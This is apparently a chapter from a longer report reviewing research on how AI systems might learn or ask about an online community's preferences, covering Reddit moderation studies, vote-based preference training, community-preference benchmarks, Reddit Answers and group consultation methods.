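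The pattern of contacts affects whether an unpopular norm can take hold. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005) simulated populations in which a few fanatics supported a norm that the vast majority opposed. Enforcement could not spread when everyone was connected to everyone else, but it could when members responded only to their immediate neighbours, because the norm could take over one neighbourhood and spread from there. The chat of seven is fully connected, so the model gives some reason to expect less enforcement of unpopular norms there. A forum could resemble the fully connected network if members all read the same front page and so see much the same behaviour, or the local one if they keep to a few threads, where they might see only the fanatics' neighbourhood.

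### What moderators remove

On large forums, moderators do most of the formal punishing, and the comments they remove are a record of the rules they enforce. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues (*The Internet's Hidden Rules*, 2018) examined 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large subreddits over ten months. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier to predict which comments its moderators would remove. They then ran the classifiers on comments removed from other subreddits to see how widely each kind of comment would be unacceptable.

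They found norms at three scales. Nearly all the subreddits would have removed some kinds of comment, such as personal attacks and racist or homophobic abuse. Other norms were shared by clusters of subreddits, and some were specific to one or a few. A forum's removals therefore combine rules that hold across most of the site with rules of its own, and only its own rules do much to distinguish it from other forums. The method counted a comment as unacceptable in another subreddit if a classifier trained there would have removed it, so the results rely on predictions about comments that subreddit's moderators never saw.

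*The Internet's Hidden Rules* used removals to study what moderators reject. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) studied what voters reward by examining highly upvoted comments in 80 subreddits. In 2016, humorous and concise comments did well in all 80. In 2022, humour did well in all but r/legaladvice. Over the same period, the number of values shared by 20 to 60 subreddits rose from 13 to 20.

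Voters can reward posts that moderators remove, as with the astronomy forum's blurry pictures of the Moon. The rules of r/science, a large forum for discussing research, forbid joke comments, so a good joke may get upvotes there until a moderator deletes it.

Announcing rules can change behaviour without showing whether members like them. J. Nathan Matias (2019), in *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms*, worked with the moderators of r/science, which then had 13 million subscribers. He randomly assigned whether each of 2,190 discussions displayed the rules at the top. Displaying them made newcomers' comments over 8 percentage points more likely to comply and increased newcomers' participation by 70 per cent on average.

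Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the announcement caused the changes. It is weaker evidence that newcomers supported the rules, because a comment counted as compliant if moderators let it stand. Newcomers may have approved of the rules or just wanted to avoid having a comment removed. The rise in participation suggests that clear rules attracted more newcomers than they put off, but it doesn't show what established members thought of the rules.

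The experiment also shows why the number of removals is a poor measure of dissent. Suppose 100 newcomers comment without the announcement and 60 comply, leaving 40 comments to remove. With the announcement, 170 comment and 68 per cent comply, leaving about 54. Moderators would have more comments to remove even though a larger share of newcomers followed the rules.

### Do members agree with their moderators?

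The most direct comparison comes from r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion they are willing to reconsider and others try to change their minds. In *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, Vinay Koshy and colleagues (2023) surveyed 798 users, asking separately about the rules and about how moderators applied them.

Users largely supported the rules, but their opinions on particular cases matched moderators' decisions only loosely. The estimated correlation between the two ranged from 0.14 to 0.45, depending on the rule, so community opinion accounted for about 2 to 20 per cent of the variation in decisions. The correlations were only slightly higher when users tried to predict what moderators would do. The mismatch therefore arose partly because users did not know how moderators applied the rules, and partly because they disagreed with some of the decisions.

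Members can endorse a rule against rudeness and still object to many of the removals moderators make under it. An assistant that learned a forum's preferences from its written rules would find more agreement among members than one that learned them from removals.

Some of the mismatch may come from moderators disagreeing with each other. *Venire* (2024) describes a system that uses machine learning to find cases moderators are likely to disagree on and sends them to a panel. If one moderator decides each case and another might have decided differently, no set of opinions could match the decisions perfectly. Suppose two moderators' decisions on the same cases had a correlation of 0.5. By the standard correction for measurement error, members' views would correlate with individual decisions at only about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5), even if members agreed perfectly with the moderators' typical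 view. Disagreement of that size could explain part of the mismatch on r/ChangeMyView, but not a correlation as low as 0.14.

Moderators and members may also disagree about who should decide. Galen Weld and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,769 Reddit users about 2,151 subreddits for *What Makes Online Communities 'Better'?*. Moderators wanted their communities to be 56.7 per cent less democratic than other members did. Members also disagreed about how safe their communities were, so even an average of members' views does not describe everyone's experience.

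Because the survey covers many subreddits but has few respondents in most of them, it is better for comparing moderators with members across Reddit than for measuring disagreement within one forum. Moderators may have good reasons for their view, since they deal with spam and abuse that other members rarely see. Still, if members want more say than moderators want them to have, an assistant should not ask moderators whether members are content with the say they have.

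The evidence about moderators comes almost entirely from large forums built around a topic. Groups of friends rarely have such moderators, and whoever created the chat may have the power to remove people without the others recognizing a right to use it. If one of the seven removed another from the chat, the other five would probably not see it as the group's decision.

### Leaving and splitting

Members who dislike how a group enforces its norms can also leave. The economist Albert Hirschman contrasted leaving with complaining in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) and argued that loyalty makes people more likely to complain before they leave. Packer draws a similar distinction between disengagement and dissent, which suggests that the more committed members often stay to argue while the less committed drift away.

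A rule looks more popular when its opponents leave the group. Suppose 24,000 of the astronomy forum's 40,000 members support a new rule and 16,000 oppose it. If 4,000 of the opponents leave, support among the remaining members rises from 60 to 67 per cent, though nobody has changed their mind. Open opposition may also fall. An assistant that compared polls from before and after the rule came in could mistake this for growing acceptance unless it kept track of who had left.

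People also leave because they have sold their telescope or found a better site. A departure is stronger evidence of dissent if it comes soon after a removal or a change in the rules, and if similar forums did not lose members at the same time. Asking former members why they left would be more direct, though those who left in anger may be the most likely to reply.

A split can be more informative than separate departures because the people who leave build something that shows what they wanted. When GNOME introduced a very different desktop design in 2011, some users who preferred the old one continued it as a separate project, MATE. The split was good evidence that some people wanted the old design enough to maintain it themselves. It didn't show how many of those who stayed with GNOME would also have preferred the old design, since switching takes effort and some people will use whatever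 their system comes with.

In a bond-based group, a member who leaves may lose her friends, so staying is weak evidence that she accepts the norms. Splitting the group is much easier than leaving it. Six of the seven friends can start another chat without the one who shares screenshots and never tell him. An assistant in the original chat would see fewer messages, but nobody rebuking him or leaving.

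## Can an AI model learn a community's preference from its posts and votes?

AI models can predict better than chance which comments a forum's members will reward, but that falls short of knowing what those members want. These methods come closest to measuring accepted practice, one of the five meanings of a group's preference. Herding, silence and tact distort public votes and posts, and a model trained on this data will learn the distortions. Nearly all the research uses Reddit, where even small groups seldom consist of friends, so it is a poor guide to bond-based groups.

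### Turning votes into training data

A developer can tell a model which forum it is writing for and then train it on that forum's votes. In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) did this with more than a million pairs of comments from 187 subreddits. Each pair contains two replies to the same question. The preferred reply must have at least twice as many upvotes and a later posting time, since an earlier reply may have more votes only because it has been on the page longer.

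They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a language model on such pairs. It starts with two copies of a model and keeps one of them fixed for reference. Let *x* be the question, *r* the name of the subreddit and *y* a reply. The gain

*g*(*y*) = log [*p*(*y* | *r*, *x*) / *p<sub>ref</sub>*(*y* | *r*, *x*)]

is positive if training has made the reply more likely. For a preferred reply *y*⁺ and a rejected one *y*⁻, training reduces the loss

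−log σ(β[*g*(*y*⁺) − *g*(*y*⁻)]),

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a given change counts. At the start both gains are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred reply becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22 (with β = 1). Ordinary DPO leaves out *r*. ComPO puts the subreddit's name in front of the question, so that the same question can have different best answers in r/askliberal and r/Conservative.

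Training the model with subreddit names helped somewhat. GPT-4 judged which of two replies would get more upvotes in the subreddit, and it chose ComPO's reply over that of a model trained without names in 55 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the topic. When the researchers gave ComPO the name of a random subreddit on the same topic, its replies beat the ones it wrote under the right name in 41 to 48 per cent of comparisons. Human judges preferred ComPO's reply in 46.5 per cent of comparisons and that of the model trained without names in 37.1 per cent, and the rest were ties.

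However, few of those judges could speak for the communities. Kumar and colleagues could not recruit enough members, so they looked for people who resembled them, such as women active on Reddit for r/AskWomen. Only 58 per cent of the judges used the subreddit they judged at least occasionally. The judges also had to predict which reply would get more upvotes, rather than choose the one they liked.

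In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained reward models on the same pairs. Without the subreddit's name, the models picked the preferred reply 63 to 66 per cent of the time. Including the name added between 0.1 and 1.2 percentage points. The gain may be small partly because readers can often tell the subreddit from the question, but it also suggests that much of what attracts upvotes is the same in many parts of Reddit.

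ComPO treats each community as if its members agreed, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, because Reddit does not publish individual votes. Suppose 70 per cent of the astronomy forum's voters upvote long technical replies and 30 per cent upvote short ones. Every comparison between a long reply and a short one will then favour the long reply. Pooling votes like this amounts to a voting rule, and the resulting data does not show the model that 30 per cent of voters preferred short replies.

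In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) used the same technique in a more sensitive setting, training a small model to help people write supportive replies on r/SuicideWatch, a peer-support subreddit for people in crisis. Some training pairs ranked comments in the top 2 per cent by score above those in the bottom 15 per cent, and others ranked popular human replies above the model's own earlier ones. After training, the model's replies averaged 0.98 for formality, compared with 0.53 for the community's. Hired raters gave the model's replies 4.36 for empathy and the community's 2.93.

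The model's replies may well be better, but the raters were not the subreddit's voters. A model that had learned what those voters like would probably write more like the people they upvote.

### Predicting which comments a forum values

Models are easier to test on comments that people have already written and voted on. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits on subjects including games, science and politics. They took equal numbers of high-scoring comments (above the 95th percentile) and low-scoring ones (below the 70th) from each subreddit, and tested whether models could tell them apart.

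Their main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen high-scoring comment above a randomly chosen low-scoring one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Suppose a model rates three high-scoring comments at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two low-scoring ones at 0.5 and 0.3. These form six high-low pairs, and the model gets only one wrong, by rating a high-scoring comment at 0.4 and a low-scoring one at 0.5. Its AUROC is therefore five out of six, or 0.83.

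| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Assume that less toxic comments are more valued | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, with the comment alone | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, with the subreddit's description and the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 (a small language model) trained on the votes, with the same context | 0.71 |
| One encoder trained on all 15 subreddits | 0.73 |
| A separate encoder for each subreddit | 0.74 |

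An encoder is a model that turns text into numbers for tasks such as classification, instead of writing text. The trained encoders beat the best prompted model, GPT-4o with context, by a wide margin, despite being far smaller.

Given plain prompts, the models rejected over 80 per cent of the comments that the subreddits had valued. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often favoured replies that showed effort over short, witty ones and marked down casual swearing. It also missed the in-jokes of gaming subreddits. In other cases, it accepted replies that sounded authoritative but contained errors or lacked the nuance that r/AskHistorians expects.

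These mistakes help explain why the absence of toxicity is such a poor proxy for what a community values. Most harmless comments are unremarkable, and a rude joke can be popular. The score of 0.45 is slightly worse than guessing, but it varied by about 0.05 between subreddits, so the measure is better described as useless than as backwards. Most of Reddit shares the rule against giving offence, so a model that has learned only that rule has learned very little about what any one forum likes.

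Goyal and colleagues conclude that communities need their own models, but their figures support this only modestly, since the separate encoders beat the shared one by just 0.01. Adding the subreddit's name and description raised Gemma's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.66, while adding the comment being answered raised it to 0.71, so the comment being answered seems to matter more than the subreddit. But the separate encoders did slightly better even though each had only about 4,000 comments to learn from and the shared one had about 60,000, which is evidence that a forum's own votes contain information about that forum.

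Such a classifier would be less reliable on a real forum than in the test. Suppose it recognises 70 per cent of high-scoring comments and wrongly flags 35 per cent of low-scoring ones. In the test, where the two kinds are equally common, two-thirds of the comments it flags are high-scoring. But 1,000 ordinary comments include 50 from the top 5 per cent and 700 from the bottom 70 per cent. The classifier would flag 35 of the 50 and 245 of the 700, so only one in eight of those 280 comments would be high-scoring. The test comments also date from 2016 and 2017, and a forum's tastes can change a good deal in nine years.

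### Picking a favourite and ranking the rest

The broadest test so far is the one that Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, built from 12,149 items and 6,919 subreddits. It has four tasks:

- **Preference identification.** Given a profile of the community, a post and about four real replies, pick the reply that the community preferred.
- **Distribution prediction.** Estimate how the community's preference is spread over the replies.
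- **Generation.** Write a reply that the community might have written.
- **Community identification.** Given the replies and how preference is spread over them, say which of several communities they came from.

Lin and Wei tested 17 models. DeepSeek-V3 was the best at picking the preferred reply, with an accuracy of 0.40, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. To score how well models ranked four replies, they used Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Grok-4 had the highest τ, 0.17, which means that it put about 58 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

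DeepSeek-R1's results show the risk of relying on one measure. Its predicted distributions were closer to the estimated ones than any other model's (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.113, where 0 is a perfect match), but its τ was only 0.01. It may have spread its estimates almost evenly over the replies, which keeps every error small without any knowledge of which reply is popular. Similarly, an assistant that knew nothing about a forum could report that opinion there is divided and often be roughly right.

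Models did worse on subreddits with few subscribers, and better when they were given the community's raw conversations instead of a summary. A small forum would probably have to give a model its past conversations, since the model is less likely to have learned much about the forum in training.

The highest accuracy was in community identification, where GPT-4o scored 0.84. Lin and Wei ran a leakage test by repeating the task without the distribution of preferences. GPT-4o kept 92 per cent of its accuracy and DeepSeek-V3 kept 94 per cent. Most models kept at least 85 per cent, so for them the task mainly measures recognition of subjects and language. A model can match a discussion of eyepieces to an astronomy forum without data on which replies its members liked, and the same threads may have been in its training data. GLM-4-32B relied more on the distribution, keeping only 70 per cent of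 its accuracy, but it was also less accurate to begin with.

### Why shares of upvotes are not shares of members

CommunityBench needs a "true" distribution of preferences to compare with the models' predictions, and Reddit does not provide one. For each comment, Reddit gives only the net score, which is upvotes minus downvotes. A comment with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes has the same net score as one with 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes, but 67 per cent of the votes on the first are positive, compared with 51 per cent on the second.

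Lin and Wei try to recover the missing votes from the upvote ratio of the original post. The most direct way is to assume that the comment has the same ratio. If *s* is the comment's net score and *r* the post's ratio, the comment then has

*U* = *rs* / (2*r* − 1) upvotes and *D* = (1 − *r*)*s* / (2*r* − 1) downvotes.

With a ratio of 0.9, both comments in the example come out at about 5.6 upvotes and 0.6 downvotes, which is badly wrong for the second. Lin and Wei also smooth the estimate by adding *k*<sub>0</sub> imaginary votes in the post's ratio, which makes the estimated share of upvotes

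(*rk*<sub>0</sub> + *U*) / (*k*<sub>0</sub> + *U* + *D*).

With the direct values of *U* and *D*, this always equals *r*, whatever the comment's score, so every comment appears exactly as well liked as the post above it. The direct formula also gives a negative number of votes for an unpopular comment under a popular post, so such comments need another rule. A different formula might behave better, but none can recover how a comment's votes were split, because the two numbers available do not contain that information.

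The benchmark then divides each reply's estimated upvotes by the total for all the replies. Even with the true counts, the result would not be the share of members who prefer each reply, because one person can upvote several. Suppose 100 members read replies A and B. Sixty like both but prefer B, 20 like only A, and 20 like neither. If they all upvote what they like, A gets 80 votes and B gets 60, so A's share is 57 per cent. But 60 of the 80 members who like at least one reply prefer B. The calculation also leaves out members who never opened the thread.

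A model with a perfect score on this task would predict how upvotes are spread, not how members are divided. Errors in the target may also explain some of the models' poor performance.

### Identity and bonds in the AI benchmarks

CommunityBench is unusual in citing the theory of common-identity and common-bond groups. Lin and Wei represented identity by having a language model summarise the 50 most upvoted posts in each subreddit as statements about the subreddit's values and outlook. They represented bonds by having the model describe the style, interaction and range of stances in a thread's top 20 comments.

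The first profile reasonably approximates a prototype, since popular posts often express what sets a group apart. The second has little to do with bonds, since strangers may banter at length and old friends may be curt. It does not record whether two people have spoken before or would miss each other if one left. CommunityBench therefore describes forums in two ways but does not compare groups held together by shared identity with groups held together by personal ties.

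In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring personal ties. They grouped 301,429 users of 112 subreddits about city life and well-being in five ways, including by subreddit and by who replied to whom. For each way of grouping, they trained a small language model to imitate the ten largest groups, then tested whether a classifier could tell which group each generated text was imitating. The classifier scored 0.262 for subreddits and 0.167 for groups based on replies, compared with about 0.10 for guessing.

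The groups built from replies had about 3,000 members on average, so they cannot have been circles of friends. The classifier also worked from word frequencies, which makes groups with different subjects easier to tell apart. The results therefore don't establish that a shared subject shapes people's writing more than personal contact does. Text from the model trained on subreddits was easier to identify but less like real comments on one standard measure (0.079 against 0.164, where higher is closer), so an imitation may be recognisable partly because it exaggerates how the group writes.

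### Learning from what a forum lets stand

Many communities have no usable record of comparisons between replies. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose to learn instead from what a community accepts. They assume that replies which suit a community tend to survive and attract engagement, so that over time they resemble one another. The method has five steps:

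1. Convert past posts and replies into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.
2. For a new post, find the most similar past posts (150 in the main test) and collect the replies to them.
3. Estimate how densely those replies cluster around each candidate reply.
4. Treat the candidate in the denser region as preferred and the other as rejected.
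5. Train a model on these pairs with DPO.

If *x* is the candidate's embedding and *x<sub>j</sub>* is that of the *j*-th of *n* past replies, the density in step 3 is proportional to

(1/*n*) ∑ exp(−‖*x* − *x<sub>j</sub>*‖² / 2σ²),

where σ now stands for how far each past reply's influence reaches. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the idea also works on a line. Suppose four past replies lie at 2, 3, 3 and 9, and σ is 1. A candidate at 3 gets 0.65, because three of them are close to it. A candidate at 8 gets 0.15, because only one is. The method prefers the first.

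Step 2 matters because a reply can be normal in one conversation and odd in another. "Lovely colours!" suits a photograph of a nebula but not a question about a broken mount. Gerard and Volkova checked the density estimates against votes in seven subreddits, using the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. When they estimated density from a random sample of each subreddit's replies, the estimates matched the votes 49 to 68 per cent of the time. When they used only replies to similar posts, accuracy rose to between 57 per cent (r/askculinary) and 72 per cent (r/askhistorians). A supervised model trained on labelled preferences scored between 65 and 80 per cent.

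Density recovers part of the information in votes without using them. It also did better when one reply had far more votes than the other. But the reference pool in this test contained both the preferred and the rejected replies, so density measured how typical a reply was rather than how well the community had received similar ones. The results show that typical replies tend to win more votes. This may be because communities have filtered out what they dislike, as Gerard and Volkova argue, or because unusual replies are more likely to be confused or off topic.

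Either way, the method tends to undervalue a good answer that nobody has given before. It also cannot detect that a group wants something it has never tried, because a candidate answer of that kind has no similar past replies to resemble.

Gerard and Volkova then trained models for eating-disorder support communities on three kinds of platform and for Russian-language communities that document conflict. Here they counted upvotes, likes, reposts and replies as signs of acceptance, although people also reply to object. AI judges compared the results with those of other methods. In a check on 200 examples, such judges had already largely agreed with human experts.

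The trained models beat the untrained one in 72 to 81 per cent of comparisons. They won 53.8 to 57.6 per cent against models given ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the community's text. This is a harder test because both methods use the same data. The lowest figure, for eating-disorder communities on Reddit, comes from the paper's results table, but the paper's text gives 58.8 per cent for the same comparison. The table's margin of error is 3.1 points, so the method's win rate there could be less than one point above an even split. Most of the improvement over the untrained model seems to come from training on the community's text rather than from estimating density.

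Gerard and Volkova warn that silent members and those who have left contribute nothing to the signal, while moderators and very active members shape it. The method also reproduces harmful norms along with useful ones, which is especially worrying in communities about eating disorders. People who coordinate their votes could change what the model learns. Gerard and Volkova recommend treating the method as a tool for analysis and not deploying it unless the community has consented and has a way to object.

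### Do newer models do better?

The models in CommunityBench and VASTU date from 2025 or earlier. On related tasks, the best newer models can infer some of a group's unstated norms from its conversation alone, without training on its votes.

For *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) wrote 38 group chats in which everyone follows a norm that nobody states. In one kind of group, for example, friends respond to bad news with a practical next step instead of sympathy. A model reads each chat and writes the next message. Eight models followed the norm in 33.2 per cent of chats on average with an ordinary prompt, and in 46.1 per cent when the prompt mentioned that there might be a relevant pattern or norm. Claude Fable 5 rose from 47.4 to 81.6 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 36.8 to 84.2, while GPT-5.5 hardly changed.

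The two best models evidently could work out the norm, but often did not act on it until the prompt told them to look for it. The first scores are low partly because the researchers discarded chats in which Gemini 3 Pro's default reply already fitted the norm. A Gemini model also judged the answers, which may have favoured Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tested what models do after breaking a norm in simulated chats whose other members react. Claude Opus 4.7 backed down, for example by apologising or changing its tone, in 84 per cent of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 80 per cent. Four open-weight models did so in 58 to 72 per cent. Across all six models, direct rebukes worked 80 per cent of the time and mockery only 61 per cent. This could be a serious weakness among friends, who may tease rather than rebuke. If one of the seven friends answers a long AI summary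 with "Thank you, professor", the assistant may mistake it for encouragement.

In both studies, language models generated the chats, and each chat had one norm to find. The simulated members had no shared past and no private wishes, so good performance shows that a model recognised an accepted practice, but not whether anyone would rather do something else.

For *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) collected comments from 207 subreddits on 2,166 news articles from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro write comments on the same articles. Telling the models which subreddit they were writing for helped them reproduce how positive or negative each community was overall, but made little difference for individual articles. The newer model matched the community's attitude 63 per cent of the time with the name and 59 per cent without it, while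 the older one went from 63 to 62.

Wen and colleagues call this a collapse. That seems too strong for attitudes, because even the most upvoted real comment matched the community's attitude only 68 per cent of the time, which left the models little room to improve. The results for tone are more worrying. With the newer model, adding the name improved the match for 95 subreddits and worsened it for 75, so the average can improve even when the model represents many communities less well. A model that correctly identifies the astronomy forum as generally sceptical of new technology may still be wrong about the forum's view of a particular proposal.

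### A system that already answers for communities

Reddit offers a tool, Reddit Answers, that searches the site's discussions and writes a single reply to a user's question. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked it 10,000 questions drawn from real posts in 20 subreddits where people seek advice or support. They asked each one three times.

When summarising a discussion, the tool strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. It was less likely to choose comments that described personal experience, and it used "I" far less often when it rewrote the comments it chose. The summary therefore repeats the thread's bias towards popular comments. Readers can scroll down a thread to find replies with few votes, but they may never learn that those replies exist if they read only the summary.

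The tool also mixed posts from different communities. Fewer than one in five of the posts it retrieved came from the subreddit where the question arose. For questions from smaller subreddits, about two-thirds of the posts came from larger ones. Goyal and colleagues do not treat staying within one subreddit as the ideal. But who supplies the answer matters a great deal when the question is what a particular group wants, even if it hardly matters for a question about a faulty laptop.

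Asking the same question twice often changed which posts the answer drew on. For questions from the larger subreddits, two runs used identical posts 42 per cent of the time. When the posts differed, the runs typically shared 26 per cent of all the posts that either had used. When the posts were the same, the answers were nearly always worded the same, so the variation came from the search rather than the writing. A member of the astronomy forum who asked how amateur astronomers feel about AI summaries could get a fluent answer drawn mostly from popular comments in other forums, and the next day get an answer drawn from a different selection of those comments.

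## How should an AI system ask a group what it prefers?

An AI system that cannot reliably infer a group's preference from its posts and votes can ask the members instead. The answers depend on whom it asks, how it words the questions and who will see the responses. Researchers have tested several ways of asking, mostly with strangers or classmates. They have not compared how well each works in identity-based and bond-based groups, so advice about how to ask either kind is largely inference.

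### Permission and information

An AI system may ask a group for permission to do something, or it may ask what members would like. The best people to ask are not always the same for both.

In April 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView alerted its 3.8 million users to an experiment that neither they nor the users had agreed to. A team at the University of Zurich had posted AI-generated comments from dozens of accounts to see whether they could change people's minds. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 (Willison, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, 2025). The researchers told the moderators about it only as "part of a disclosure step" in the study (Ho, 2025). Some of the comments were written as if by rape survivors, or by Black people who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

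Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study, although the lead researcher received a warning. Reddit's top lawyer then said the company was considering legal action. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university said the results would not be published.

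Telling every user in advance would have changed what the experiment measured, since people may argue differently with a bot. But the researchers could have asked the moderators for permission in confidence, an obvious choice because the moderators run the forum. The moderators would have been a less reliable source on what users wanted. In the survey of 798 of the forum's users, opinions on particular cases matched the moderators' decisions only loosely.

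The second dispute concerned AI summaries, as in the astronomy forum. In 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, planned a two-week trial of AI-written article summaries for mobile site users who opted in. Neowin's *Wikipedia suffers backlash from human editors over AI summaries, prompting feature pause* reports that comments on the project's discussion page included "Yuck" and "strongest possible oppose". The Foundation paused the project.

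The Wikimedia Foundation had raised the idea of AI summaries in March on a page for technical discussions. A Foundation manager later admitted that it could have introduced the idea and started the discussion better, according to *"Yuck": Wikipedia pauses AI summaries after editor revolt*. Many editors also pointed out that articles already begin with a summary, which editors have often written with great care.

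The editors' objections were a good reason to stop the trial, because Wikipedia depends on their unpaid work and its reputation is partly theirs. But the summaries were meant for readers, and the objections were weak evidence of what readers wanted. The trial would have provided some evidence, but only about readers interested enough to opt in.

One editor, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*, argued that Wikipedia didn't need to outdo Google just because Google had introduced AI summaries. Self-categorization theorists would expect this kind of comparison with a rival in an identity-based group. An assistant reading the discussion could have learned much about what editors think Wikipedia stands for, but not how many readers would find a summary useful.

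English Wikipedia has since restricted generative AI in other ways. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a review of 2025, reports that the site prohibits AI-generated images and the use of generative AI in talk-page discussions. The site also adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles. These rules govern contributors, so they don't show whether readers would like summaries either.

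Even people with formal authority over a group may doubt that they can give permission on its behalf. *Creating Group Rules with AI* (Nayak, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 administrators of WhatsApp groups in India, who were shown designs for an AI moderation tool. Administrators of large, formal groups were fairly open to letting the tool read messages, but many felt they had no right to decide this alone. Several wanted members to give explicit consent that they could later withdraw. The researchers did not interview ordinary members, who may have been more or less cautious.

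### Reaching people who rarely post

A chat of seven friends has a list of members, and an assistant can ask all of them. The astronomy forum has regular posters, silent readers, moderators and newcomers. Its list of 40,000 accounts probably includes people who left years ago and omits anyone who reads without an account.

The easiest method is to pin a poll to the front page. Suppose again that 75 per cent of the 400 most active members want automatic summaries (option X), compared with 30 per cent of the other 39,600. If 80 per cent of the active members vote but only 2 per cent of the others do, the poll collects about 1,100 votes and shows 43 per cent support for X, although about 30 per cent of all members want it.

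Now suppose the assistant writes privately to 1,000 randomly chosen members, and replies come from 80 per cent of the active ones and 10 per cent of the others. It gets only 107 answers, but from them it estimates support at about 33 per cent. Chance could move this estimate by nine points in either direction. Inviting more people would reduce that error, but more votes in the open poll would correct its bias only if they came from people who usually stay silent.

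Newcomers need separate attention. They may benefit most from a summary of a thread with 300 posts, but they know the least about what other members expect. Their answers are therefore much more useful as evidence of what they want than of the forum's norms.

### "I want", "most of us want" and "members should"

Small changes in wording can change what a question measures. Each question in the table could go to a member of the astronomy forum.

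| Question | What the answer measures |
|---|---|
| When would you like me to summarise threads? | Her private preference, if nobody else will see the answer |
| When would most members like me to summarise threads? | Her belief about what the others want |
| Should members have to accept summaries of their posts? | What she approves of |
| Would most members disapprove if I posted a summary without being asked? | Her belief about what the others approve of |
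| How often do members post AI summaries now? | The descriptive norm, as she perceives it |

She could reasonably want summaries for herself and still think nobody should have to let software process their posts. The statement "members should accept summaries" is also ambiguous, because she might take it to be about her own principles or the forum's rules.

The organisational psychologist David Chan (1998) described several ways to measure a property of a group from its members' answers. In direct consensus, people answer about themselves, and researchers treat the average as a property of the group if the answers are similar enough. In referent-shift consensus, people answer about the group. In dispersion models, researchers treat the spread of the answers as the property they want to measure.

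Agreement means different things under the first two. Suppose the five forum members who privately want 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 on the 11-point scale all say that "the forum" wants 7. Their answers about the group agree, but their own wishes still range from 4 to 8. An assistant that asked only about the forum would report a consensus on 7, but it would have measured the prototype, or at least a shared belief, rather than a shared preference.

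One way to measure a norm is to reward people for predicting each other's answers. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) asked participants how socially appropriate it was for one person to divide money with another in various ways, and paid them if their answer to a randomly chosen question matched the most common one. Participants judged a selfish division more harshly when it involved taking money that the other person already held, even if the final split was the same.

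The payment gives people a reason to set aside their own opinions. Suppose a forum member likes summaries but thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that most people will call them inappropriate. With two possible answers and a £5 prize for matching the majority, answering "inappropriate" is worth £3.50 to her on average and "appropriate" £1.50. The method is therefore suitable for learning about norms but not private preferences. It would also reproduce pluralistic ignorance. If the seven friends who secretly dislike their bar were paid to match each other's answers, they could all win by saying they like it.

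An AI system could also ask people about those they know. Mirta Galesic and colleagues (2018) asked voters how they and their social contacts intended to vote. The answers about contacts improved predictions of the 2016 American and 2017 French presidential elections. Such questions may help because each respondent reports on several people, including some who would never answer a poll.

A social-circle question would probably do worse on the astronomy forum, because members mostly know of each other through posts. Suppose 80 per cent of the members a typical respondent can think of are among the 400 most active. Even if she knows all their views, the average answer would put support for X at 66 per cent (0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 30), more than twice the true figure. In the friends' chat, everyone can be asked for their own view, and friends miss more than half of their disagreements anyway. The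 question seems best suited to groups too large to ask everyone but whose members know a fair cross-section of the others, such as a village or a large workplace.

### Trials with strangers

Two well-known trials used AI to help people find positions they could share. In the Habermas Machine trial, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind asked small groups of people in Britain to consider political questions. Each person first wrote an opinion privately. A language model then drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings to select a statement, which the participants criticised so that the model could revise it.

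The 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views tended to converge during the process. The researchers also repeated it with a demographically representative sample of the British public.

Having people write their opinions before seeing anyone else's is a sensible precaution in any group. But the trial's method produces a statement that people are willing to endorse, not a summary of what they want. If three of five people want AI summaries on request and two want none, all five might endorse "AI summaries need careful limits". The trial is also only indirect evidence about forums and friends, because its participants had no shared group or friendships to protect.

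Collective Constitutional AI, by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. The participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 per person by Anthropic's count. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a set of principles and trained a model on them. This model showed less social bias in a standard test than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well in language and mathematics.

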